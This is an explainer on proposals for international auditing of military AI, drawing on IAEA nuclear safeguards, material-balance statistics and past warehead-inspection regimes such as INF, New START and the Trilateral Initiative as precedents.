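# International auditing of military AI systems and the IAEA safeguards precedent

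## What it means to audit military AI from outside

International auditing of military AI is a proposal for an independent body, answerable to many states, that would examine the AI systems armed forces use and report whether those systems match their owners' claims. Several scholars, officials and diplomats have proposed versions of it, often with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna whose inspectors check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. People cite it because its inspectors, although they do not audit weapons, have worked for decades inside states that distrust one another, on a technology with both civilian and military uses.

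No international body audits military AI today. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* found no global agreement regulating military AI, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks. The research institute SIPRI (2025) found no dedicated framework for AI in nuclear systems. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026) reports that the United Nations' new 40-member scientific panel on AI has a mandate that covers only non-military uses. In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold three days of informal exchanges on military AI, with the United States and Russia voting against.

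States have come closest to agreeing on rules for military AI in the case of autonomous weapons, which they have discussed for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the delegates settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal status. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Pearson notes in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that both China and the United States declined to sign even a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI in February 2026.

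### The systems in question

Military AI here means any AI that armed forces use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) defines it similarly, as systems that a national military develops, operates or uses. Both definitions include a lot of office software, which nobody proposes to inspect. The inspection proposals cover roughly four kinds of system.

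The Belfer Center's study group names the war in Ukraine as the most visible case of AI and autonomous weapons on a battlefield. Autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. States disagree about this definition. Bruun and colleagues report that India, Japan and Singapore want a weapon to count only if it performs all three functions, since a looser test might include ordinary guided missiles. Other states, including the United Kingdom and New Zealand, reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that a separate requirement could narrow the category too far. The choice of definition would determine which weapons a state had to declare to an auditor.

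Targeting and decision aids help people choose what to attack but leave the attack itself to them. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the US military used AI during the 2026 war against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the process. It warns against acting on such assessments without checking the underlying intelligence, and cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people. Outsiders describe Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, which generate targets in Gaza, very differently, and no international auditor has examined either system. The Belfer Center's study group credits them with high-precision targeting, while *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) cites reporting that such tools contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm, partly because of their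 limited accuracy.

Cyber tools attack or defend computer networks. On the defensive side, Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the United States has made progress in bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but that nuclear applications are a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

Those command systems are called NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. NC3 consists of the people and systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes a president's authority over nuclear weapons from NC3, the means of exercising it, which includes buildings, equipment, procedures and staff. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Early warning comes first. According to *No one can hear you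 screen* (Combs, 2026), the head of US Space Command told an audience in Washington in April that satellites and radars detect a launch, and the information goes to forces in the field and to national leaders.

Agahi describes today's American warning systems as semi-automated, with software that detects and tracks possible launches and human operators who interpret the result. In September 2025 Space Operations Command, part of the US Space Force, accepted new data-processing software for its missile-warning squadron and said it improved speed, accuracy and resistance to cyberattack. Machine learning is arriving more slowly. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, wrote in 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state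 intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). That judgment now needs qualifying, at least for the systems that protect the network, because of the cybersecurity work that Scharre and Depp describe.

Strategic AI is the part of military AI whose failure or misuse could affect nuclear weapons or set off war between major powers. It includes systems outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan worries mainly that an image-recognition program or a language model used for a conventional purpose could shape an assessment that later reaches a nuclear decision-maker who does not know that AI contributed to it. Anyone listing strategic AI for inspection would have to decide how far back to trace such indirect influence.

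### Assurance, TEVV, audit and verification

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. That property must be specific, such as "reports no more than one false launch a year"; "safe" is too vague. *Trust by Design?*, a policy brief on military AI, similarly emphasizes reliance that people can justify through testable properties, enforceable processes and accountable actors. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have replaced the established terms and methods of safety engineering with ill-defined substitutes, and that this has lowered the standard that AI must meet for military use.

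A military gains assurance mainly through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks it runs on its own systems. Here, "verification" means checking whether a system meets its written specification, and "validation" means checking whether it does the job its users need. Assaad and Dorsey want these checks to run from planning through to deployment and to resume with each software update. They also complain that militaries and their suppliers often sideline the checks for speed. Even diligent testing is limited, because no dataset captures everything a battlefield may contain.

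In an audit, someone other than the developer or operator checks a claim against evidence. The auditor can be from the same country. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 review in which the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the Pentagon to build a framework for measuring progress on its joint command network. That review was external but domestic, and it dealt more with management than with how any AI model behaves.

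From here on, "verification" has its arms-control meaning of checking whether a state keeps a commitment it has made to other states. If the owner agreed, an inspector could audit a targeting system against its manufacturer's claims without any such commitment, but verification would require one.

Suppose a defence ministry runs a model through 10,000 simulated crises and the model never produces a forbidden output. The ministry has fair grounds for confidence in that result because it knows who chose the scenarios, knows that nobody discarded any failures, and can trace the model from the laboratory to the field. A rival government knows none of this. It has only a report, and a state that had cheated would publish the same one, so the rival needs evidence that a cheating state could not easily produce.

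In arms control, such evidence has usually come from physical measurements, which trained experts on either side can check against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent yet. In their view, research on interpreting a model's reasoning from its internal workings has not matured enough for experts everywhere to accept its findings as conclusive. If they are right, an international auditor would have to rely more than nuclear inspectors do on access, records and control of the test.

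Evidence never removes all doubt, and governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. An essay in War on the Rocks describes the Cold War talks on a nuclear test ban, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspections would have helped, but they would also have given each side chances to spy. The two governments proposed different numbers of inspections, and each number reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty to tolerate. They eventually signed a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

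### Preventing accidents, enforcing the law, reassuring rivals

Proposals for outside audits tend to mix three purposes: preventing malfunctions, checking compliance with the laws of war, and preventing miscalculation that leads to unintended escalation. All three issues appear in Bruun and colleagues' summary of the concerns that states sent to the UN secretary-general for his 2025 report on military AI.

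An auditor trying to prevent accidents would resemble an air-accident investigator, finding out how a system fails, how often, and under what conditions. The useful evidence is test results from realistic settings, logs, and records of near misses. The audit is for the force that operates the system, which has good reason to want to know about failures. Agahi points out that technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms, and she sees a role for AI in spotting a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes its signal for an attack.

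Compliance with the laws of war depends much more on how people use a system than on its software. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons for legality, and Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass such a review. They see the problem in how the systems are used, because the speed and volume of machine-generated targets make it harder to take the care that the law demands. A system's use can also change after it is introduced. The Pentagon's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later used it for targeting, which would call for a new review. An auditor who studied only the software would miss all of this. Auditors need evidence of who approved a strike, what that person saw, how long they had and what they knew about civilians nearby, and that evidence has to satisfy commanders,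 courts and the public.

An audit meant to reassure a rival has the most demanding audience, a foreign general staff that assumes deception. Shanahan argues that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising. If so, a state with a harmless system would benefit from proving that it is harmless. Some reassurance may be possible without inspection. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues for confidence-building measures, steps such as hotlines or notifications that make a state's intentions easier to read without limiting its weapons. An audit would go further by giving the rival evidence.

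Achieving one of these purposes can work against another. Shanahan describes AI that could reliably find submerged missile submarines, which states count on to retaliate after a first strike. Such a system might never malfunction or break the laws of war, but certifying that it was reliable would frighten the other side even more. Operators need a full list of a warning system's weaknesses, but an attacker could use it too. An auditor would therefore need to know whom a finding is for before deciding what to collect or publish.

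### A declaration about early warning

Reassurance about nuclear weapons is the hardest case. Suppose a nuclear-armed state runs an early-warning AI model that combines satellite, radar and intelligence feeds into one assessment of whether missiles are on their way. The state declares to its rivals that the model cannot transmit a launch order and that the deployed version is the one it tested. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents endorsed the general principle that humans keep control of nuclear weapons, and such a declaration would make that principle somewhat more specific. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for this kind of move from broad principle to operational safeguards.

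In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals with a September 2026 deadline, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit sought AI software to combine video, satellite imagery, radar and classified reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It wanted results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software is to serve human operators through visual displays and drive automated command-and-control workflows through direct machine-to-machine links. Its components must be independently upgradable. Such links are very different from a channel for launching weapons, but a foreign observer who read the call would want to know where they end and which version of the software is currently running.

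To check the hypothetical state's declaration, an outsider would have to establish several things:

- where the declared system begins and ends, and whether it includes the software that reads the model's output;
- which people and machines receive that output, and whether any path from them, however roundabout, lets the model send a launch order without a human decision;
- whether someone could add such a path after the inspectors leave;
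- whether the model on the operational machines has the same weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour), the same surrounding software and the same settings as the one the state tested;
- whether that remains true after updates;
- whether the state has a second, undeclared system that does the same work.

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "cannot." Ten thousand trials without a launch order would show only that the model did not send one in those trials. To establish that it cannot send one, the outsider would have to check connections and permissions, most of which lie outside the model. The whole audit would also have to be done without the outsider learning how the state detects missiles or how an enemy might blind its sensors.

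Shanahan warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust machines, which grows worse under time pressure and stress. If the model wrongly reported an attack, a leader with minutes to decide might believe it and give the order in person. Both halves of the declaration would still be true. To cover that case, the state would also have to declare how often the model errs and how its operators are to treat its output.

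## How IAEA safeguards turn declarations into conclusions

Two of the questions about the early-warning model closely resemble questions in nuclear inspection. IAEA inspectors ask whether a state's declaration is true, which they call correctness, and whether it leaves anything out, which they call completeness. For its first three decades of inspecting, the agency worked almost entirely on correctness. It gained most of its tools for completeness only after a state whose accounts were in order turned out to have a hidden weapons programme.

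The agency calls its checks safeguards. Their main object is plutonium and uranium, which inspectors can weigh, sample, seal and count.

### Four layers of law

The IAEA's founding Statute came into force in 1957. According to the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), the Statute allows it to safeguard anything it supplies or supervises, so that its help does not "further any military purpose". The agency may also safeguard other nuclear activities if the states concerned ask it to. A state's duties, including accepting inspectors, therefore come from the agreement it signs with the agency rather than from the Statute alone. These agreements have followed three main models.

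The oldest model safeguards agreement still in use, INFCIRC/66, dates from the 1960s and is named after the IAEA information circular that published it. Its text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). It covers only particular items. If a country imports a reactor under such an agreement, safeguards apply to the reactor, its fuel and the plutonium that forms in the fuel, but not to a second reactor that the country builds itself next door. Inspectors may audit the records and measure the safeguarded material, but they may not operate the plant or direct its staff, and they may request only the design information they need for the job. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, have agreements of this kind.

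The treaty, in force since 1970, led to much broader safeguards. Every member without nuclear weapons promises to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard text for these comprehensive agreements, a state declares its entire stock and inspectors routinely visit the places that hold it. If the agency thinks the state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, though it has rarely done so. In mid-2025, three members without nuclear weapons had no comprehensive agreement in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, as the EU (2026) noted in a statement to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors.

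A safeguards agreement can be in force and still give inspectors very little information or access. States with hardly any nuclear material may add a small quantities protocol, and the original version of that protocol suspended both the state's duty to submit a first inventory and the IAEA's right to inspect. The Board replaced the text in 2005, but some states kept the old one, and the agency now declines to draw any conclusion about them. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency drew conclusions for 175 states that year and none for the 15 that still had the old protocol.

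Iraq exposed a deeper weakness. It had a comprehensive agreement from 1972, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with a mandate from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium (raise its share of the isotope uranium-235) for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at secret sites, and some at Tuwaitha, in buildings that safeguards inspectors had no routine reason to enter. Even a careful audit of the declared fuel would not have found this work, which was the nuclear equivalent of the undeclared second system in the early-warning example.

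Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date the most significant changes in safeguards to the years after 1991. The main legal change was the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997 and which states may add to their existing agreements. A state that does so must also describe every building on its nuclear sites, report its nuclear plans for the next ten years, and report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as enrichment research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors gain what the agency calls complementary access, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site for other work. They still cannot search the country at will. Away from nuclear sites, they mainly visit places the state has listed, though they may name other locations for environmental sampling.

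By mid-2025, the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, 144 of which also had an Additional Protocol in force. The other 47 had chosen not to accept a protocol or had not finished bringing one into force.

### How much material, and how quickly

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

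These figures combine the amount a simple first bomb needs with an allowance for metal lost in casting and machining. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. A skilled designer needs less, and the US government has publicly said that 4 kg is hypothetically enough. The 8 kg figure is therefore a planning number, and a capable state that diverted 5 kg would stay below it but might still have a weapon.

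The second number is a deadline based on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. Separated plutonium is almost ready to use. Plutonium inside used reactor fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, so a state must first extract it chemically, a process called reprocessing. Low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors, needs further enrichment.

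| Material | Significant quantity | Approximate conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as pure oxide | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal, 1 to 3 weeks as pure oxide | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
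| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency's conversion times assume a state that already has the secret facilities it needs, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the device. The time runs from when the material leaves the plant. This is very cautious for most countries but not cautious enough for one that really had prepared, because it could finish working plutonium metal into parts in ten days and the inspectors might not return for another three weeks. The goals also allow the agency to inspect less often in a state where it has concluded that no undeclared nuclear activity exists, so the timing of visits depends partly on its judgment about the whole country.

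### A year at a plutonium plant

At a hypothetical plant that turns plutonium powder into reactor fuel, in a state with a comprehensive agreement, inspectors start work before any plutonium arrives. The state sends the IAEA the plant's design, and inspectors walk through the building to compare it with the drawings, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) calls design information verification in its tutorial. They check that the design is complete and decide where to measure material and place cameras. In Japan, the IAEA is already doing this at a fuel plant whose main building will not be complete until about March 2028. These visits continue throughout a plant's life because an operator can add a pipe or a door later.

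Once the plant is running, the operator records every delivery, shipment and change in stock. A national authority collects these records and reports them to the IAEA. By June 2025, 127 states were using a secure online portal for such declarations. The inspectors compare the reports with the plant's books, and the shipments with what operators at the receiving plants report.

About once a year the operator stops work, clears out the process equipment as far as possible, and lists everything in stock. Inspectors pick items from the list at random, count and weigh them, measure their radiation with portable instruments, and take small samples of some for chemical analysis. The samples go to the agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria or to one of 26 partner laboratories in countries including China, Russia and the United States. The IAEA sends test samples round the network to check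 that the laboratories agree, so a state that dislikes a result has difficulty blaming it on a rival's laboratory.

Because the plant handles separated plutonium, the one-month goal applies, and inspectors need to return or otherwise check the stock through the year. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. If an inspector has measured a container once and the seal is still intact a month later, the container doesn't need to be measured again. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. Cameras maintain it for material that has to move, and some instruments send their data directly to Vienna. In the year to mid-2025, the agency's cameras, seals and unattended instruments worked more than 99.9% of the time. Continuity is hard to restore once lost, and it is easily lost. In Iran, the agency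 has lost it for 440 kg of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026).

Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloth to collect microscopic particles. Enrichment and reprocessing release particles that are very hard to clean away, and a laboratory can often tell from a few of them what a building has been used for. This environmental sampling is the only routine measure at the plant aimed mainly at undeclared activities. The results are not always conclusive, because a particle of highly enriched uranium in a building that should contain none may have come from secret enrichment or arrived on second-hand equipment.

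### Balancing the books

At the end of the year the inspectors can work out how much plutonium is missing from the accounts. The calculation is a subtraction:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose the plant began the year with 50 kg, received 800 kg, shipped 795 kg as finished fuel, and had 52 kg at the end. Then:

50 + 800 − 795 − 52 = 3 kg

A shortfall of three kilograms in a plant's plutonium accounts does not by itself mean that anyone took the material. Plutonium collects in pipes and filters, and every instrument has some error, so even a plant from which nothing has been taken will show a small loss in one year and a small gain in another. Whether a loss is suspicious depends on the size of the measurement errors.

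Suppose the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 kg, which is 1% of the plutonium received. If nothing is missing and the errors follow a bell curve, the result will be within 8 kg of zero in about two years out of three. If the inspectors accept a false-alarm rate of 5%, they will accuse an honest plant in about one year out of twenty. The alarm threshold for that rate is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 13 kg. The result of 3 kg is well below it.

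If a state has taken one significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg, enough for a bomb), the yearly balance will usually be below the alarm threshold too. The results now scatter around 8 kg instead of zero, so measurement errors have to add about 5 kg more to set off the alarm. The chance of that is about 26%, so roughly three times in four the alarm does not go off.

The reading of 3 kg is also poor evidence that the plant is honest, because on these assumptions it is only about 1.13 times as likely when nothing is missing as when 8 kg is missing.

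Inspectors could lower the threshold, but to catch the 8 kg diversion 95% of the time they would need an alarm at any result above minus 5 kg, and a plant that had diverted nothing would then trigger it in about 74% of years. Better instruments would help more, but the standard deviation would have to fall from 8 kg to about 2.4 kg, or 0.3% of the plutonium received, to detect 95% of such diversions while keeping false alarms at 5%. That is difficult in a plant full of powder, scrap and residues. It is harder still in larger plants, because the errors grow with throughput while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same.

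Closing the material balance more often helps inspectors detect a sudden diversion. A generous set of assumptions is that they can close a separate balance each month and that the monthly errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 2.3 kg (8 kg divided by the square root of 12). If they set the monthly thresholds to keep the false-alarm rate for the whole year at 5%, they will detect a diversion of 8 kg in a single month about 80% of the time. If a state instead takes two-thirds of a kilogram every month, it will set off an alarm in only about 11% of years. Adding up the twelve months would raise that to 26%, but this is the same test as the annual balance.

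All of this also assumes that the operator's figures are honest. A state that had removed 8 kg could report 8 kg more closing stock than it had, and the equation would balance. Inspectors therefore measure randomly chosen items themselves and compare the results with the operator's figures. For every plant that handles loose material and holds or processes more than one significant quantity, the IAEA prepares a report on whether the state's figures agree with one another and with the inspectors' results.

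Seals and cameras fill much of the remaining gap because their errors are of a different kind. Inspectors don't have to estimate the plutonium in a sealed container every year. They count the containers and check the seals, and the count is either right or wrong. Where the material is loose, cameras and radiation detectors monitor the building's exits, so a thief has to get the plutonium past them as well as keep the loss within the measurement error. If the material balance misses a diversion 74% of the time and the cameras miss it 10% of the time, both miss it about 7% of the time, provided the two failures are independent. They may not be, because the state controls the building and its power supply, and a planner who knows both systems will look for a way to beat them together. The agency's draft plan for the fuel plant in Japan relies heavily on unattended instruments that send their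 data out of the building, including devices that measure the plutonium inside the sealed boxes where workers handle it.

### From a plant to a country

Results from a single plant cannot show whether a state has a secret one. To look for secret plants, the IAEA assigns each state a group of staff who bring together everything the agency knows about it. The group checks whether the state's declarations are consistent with one another, then compares them with the inspection results and with outside information such as commercial satellite images and trade records. If a company has imported parts suited to centrifuges and the state has declared no enrichment work, the group has reason to ask the state about the parts and may have grounds for a visit.

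The same group decides what inspectors should look for next. It works out how the state could obtain material for a bomb, for instance by diverting used fuel and reprocessing it in secret, and estimates how long each route would take. The IAEA sorts the routes by time (up to two years, two to five years, and five years or more) and puts the most effort into the short ones and those that involve the most sensitive material. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped it define a standard hypothetical secret plant with fixed processing times to keep the estimates consistent. By mid-2025 the agency had used the revised method for 45 states, and in nearly all of them the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell.

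Committees within the agency review the group's evaluation, and separate teams re-examine a selection of states each year. The agency then reports its conclusions to the Board. Their wording depends on the kind of agreement and on how much the inspectors were able to see. The IAEA published these totals for 2023:

| Kind of state | What the IAEA concluded | Number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, with the evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 74 |
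| Other states with a comprehensive agreement | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 107 |
| Item-specific agreement (INFCIRC/66) | The safeguarded material, facilities or other items remained in peaceful activities | 3 |
| Nuclear-weapon states under the treaty | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities | 5 |

The difference between "all" and "declared" in the first two rows reflects the lesson of Iraq. The agency can use the word "all" only if it has looked with the wider access that the Additional Protocol gives and found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. It calls this the broader conclusion. A state does not receive it just by having the protocol in force. According to the EU, 75 states had the broader conclusion for 2025, and the agency was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force.

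A state can also lose the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong. The agency could not draw it for Ukraine in 2025 because the war kept inspectors from some of the material Ukraine had declared, although they found nothing that suggested a weapons risk. The difference between being unable to check and finding a violation matters a good deal to a government deciding how to respond.

Other governments see the IAEA's conclusion and a summary of the work behind it, but seldom the evidence. The agency shares confidential information only with staff who need it, and gives the Board details about a particular state only as far as the Board's duties require. Most of the world therefore relies on the independence of the staff, the shared laboratories and standard methods, and the knowledge that inspectors apply similar tests to every state with a similar agreement.

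### What the work costs

In 2025 inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications on the ground in 191 states, according to a video the IAEA showed at its safeguards symposium in November 2026. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports the video's other totals: nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 cameras in place, more than 24,000 seals checked, and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images bought. Two years earlier the agency had made 3,136 verifications and bought 1,768 images, so verifications have fallen slightly while image purchases have risen by more than half.

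The IAEA employed 848 safeguards staff in 2023, on a regular budget of €162 million and another €28 million in voluntary contributions. It monitored 1,367 facilities and smaller locations holding 235,939 significant quantities of nuclear material, each potentially enough for a bomb, at about €800 per quantity. Inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field, an average of ten or eleven days per location, though a plutonium plant needs far more and a university laboratory far less. An IAEA brochure puts the number of inspectors at over 275, so most of the department's staff do other work, such as analysing data, running laboratories and maintaining equipment. New inspectors take a six-month introductory course, and the two most recent classes the agency has reported had only 11 trainees each.

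The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets. The regular budget pays for inspections, but new methods and instruments depend heavily on money, equipment and expertise donated by member states, including some that the agency inspects. The agency is now also seeking private donors. Any body that copied this model would need to ask how far it could rely on the governments it inspects to fund new ways of detecting their violations.

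### What safeguards leave out

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards only in states that do not have nuclear weapons. The five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, accept them voluntarily. Each offers the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses a few to inspect. The United States and Britain made the first offers in 1967, in response to a complaint that inspections would burden only the nuclear industries of countries without nuclear weapons. The offers were never meant to limit an arsenal. A nuclear-weapon state can keep a facility off the list, and it can usually withdraw material from safeguards later.

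The offers still have some practical value. In 2021 the United States asked the IAEA to consider safeguarding plutonium that it plans to bury in a deep repository, and the two have since installed and tested monitoring equipment at the plant that will ship it. But the agency's conclusion about a nuclear-weapon state covers only the facilities it selected, not warheads, the factories that make them or the material set aside for them.

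States without nuclear weapons have an exemption too. They promise under the treaty not to make nuclear explosives, but this doesn't rule out other military uses, such as submarine reactors. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 therefore lets a state take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use. The state must tell the agency what it is doing, confirm that the material will not go into weapons, and agree on an arrangement covering how long the exemption lasts and what the state will report. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

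No state has yet used the exemption, but Australia, which plans to buy nuclear-powered submarines, may be the first. *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, mentions continuing consultations with the IAEA about an arrangement under the exemption. The exemption matters because some naval reactors, including American and British ones, use highly enriched uranium, and a single submarine can carry many significant quantities. The IAEA lists safeguards for naval reactors among the capabilities for which it most needs outside help.

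Paragraph 14 also limits what the agency may learn. The agency's agreement to an arrangement covers matters such as timing and reporting, and must not involve approval of the military activity or classified knowledge of it. While the fuel was in use, the state would keep the inspectors informed of the total quantity and composition of its unsafeguarded material but would not have to show them the reactor.

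## How inspectors have handled military secrets

Under the submarine exemption, IAEA inspectors would stay away from the reactor and rely on what the state told them about its fuel. In a few other cases, outsiders have come much closer to military secrets. They have taken neutron readings from nuclear warheads through the walls of missile canisters, counted warheads under covers, and walked through a former bomb factory. These cases resemble an audit of military AI more than a visit to a power station does, because the host was determined to hide something and the inspectors still needed an answer.

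### Counting warheads through a closed canister

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one warhead and could fly 10,500 km. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, and the Soviet Union planned to station SS-25s at former SS-20 bases. American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20.

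Accounts differ on how alike the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles were. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) supports only a limited resemblance. It let each side build one permitted type of missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile. The clause does not name the SS-25, but the SS-25 fits it. The complete missiles differed, since the SS-25 had three stages and the SS-20 had two, but the canister hid the differences from inspectors.

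American inspectors checked Soviet missiles inside closed canisters by measuring neutrons. Plutonium in a warhead gives off fast neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an official history of the American inspections, describes the method. In the summer of 1989, an American team visited one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base and recorded the neutrons outside the canisters. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks. On later visits, inspectors measured each canister from the outside while their escorts watched and kept their own copy of the data. A missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings were.

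A 50% tolerance was enough because the inspectors only had to tell one warhead from three. If all the warheads gave off neutrons at about the same rate, three would produce roughly three times the reading of one. Such a crude measurement revealed little about a warhead's design, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to accept. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, no other verification measure in the treaty dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.

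The detector could count warheads but not identify missiles, so an SS-20 carrying a single warhead might have passed. The random opening gave some protection, since inspectors at a base with nine canisters, one of them illegal, would have had a one-in-nine chance of picking it. The treaty also let American inspectors monitor the gates of the missile factory at Votkinsk for up to 13 years. They could weigh and measure the canisters that came out, make images of the contents, and look inside eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah.

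New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, also relied on radiation detectors from 2011. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, the host opened its front end and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects without ever seeing a bare warhead. They could check any object the host declared non-nuclear for neutrons. Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that the original detectors were built in the late 1980s for the INF Treaty. When the United States replaced them, Russia examined the new equipment for 30 days before approving it.

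The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused to readmit inspectors in 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in 2023. Before the treaty expired, the Quincy Institute urged Washington to accept a Russian offer of a one-year extension and to pair it with verification. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, inspectors had been absent for almost six years, although the instruments and procedures still worked. According to the Center for Global Security Research (2026), a senior American official said the following day that any future agreement must cover Russia's whole arsenal and take account of China's nuclear build-up.

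### The Trilateral Initiative

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way to put plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons under permanent international monitoring. Some of this plutonium was still in the form of warhead parts, and the monitoring could not reveal how the weapons worked.

Ordinary safeguards would have been inadequate. Shea notes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the United States had placed ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium and two tonnes of plutonium under voluntary safeguards in 1993 but could withdraw the material at will. Standard instruments would also have shown inspectors classified details. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, so the United States and Russia had a legal duty, as well as a military motive, to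 keep such details from international inspectors.

Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, describes four levels of ambition that the parties considered. Inspectors could accept only unclassified material, accept classified material without trying to establish that it came from a warhead, confirm that an object was a warhead of a particular model, or follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The parties chose the second option, so a successful inspection would show that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, but not that anyone had dismantled a bomb. Each state would also choose what to submit, so the system could not reveal hidden warheads.

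The parties decided how many containers to check using an informal rule that the loss of about 1% of the monitored stock could matter strategically. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers and the host has secretly emptied ten. Inspectors who choose containers at random must check about 260 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one empty one, assuming the instrument is always accurate.

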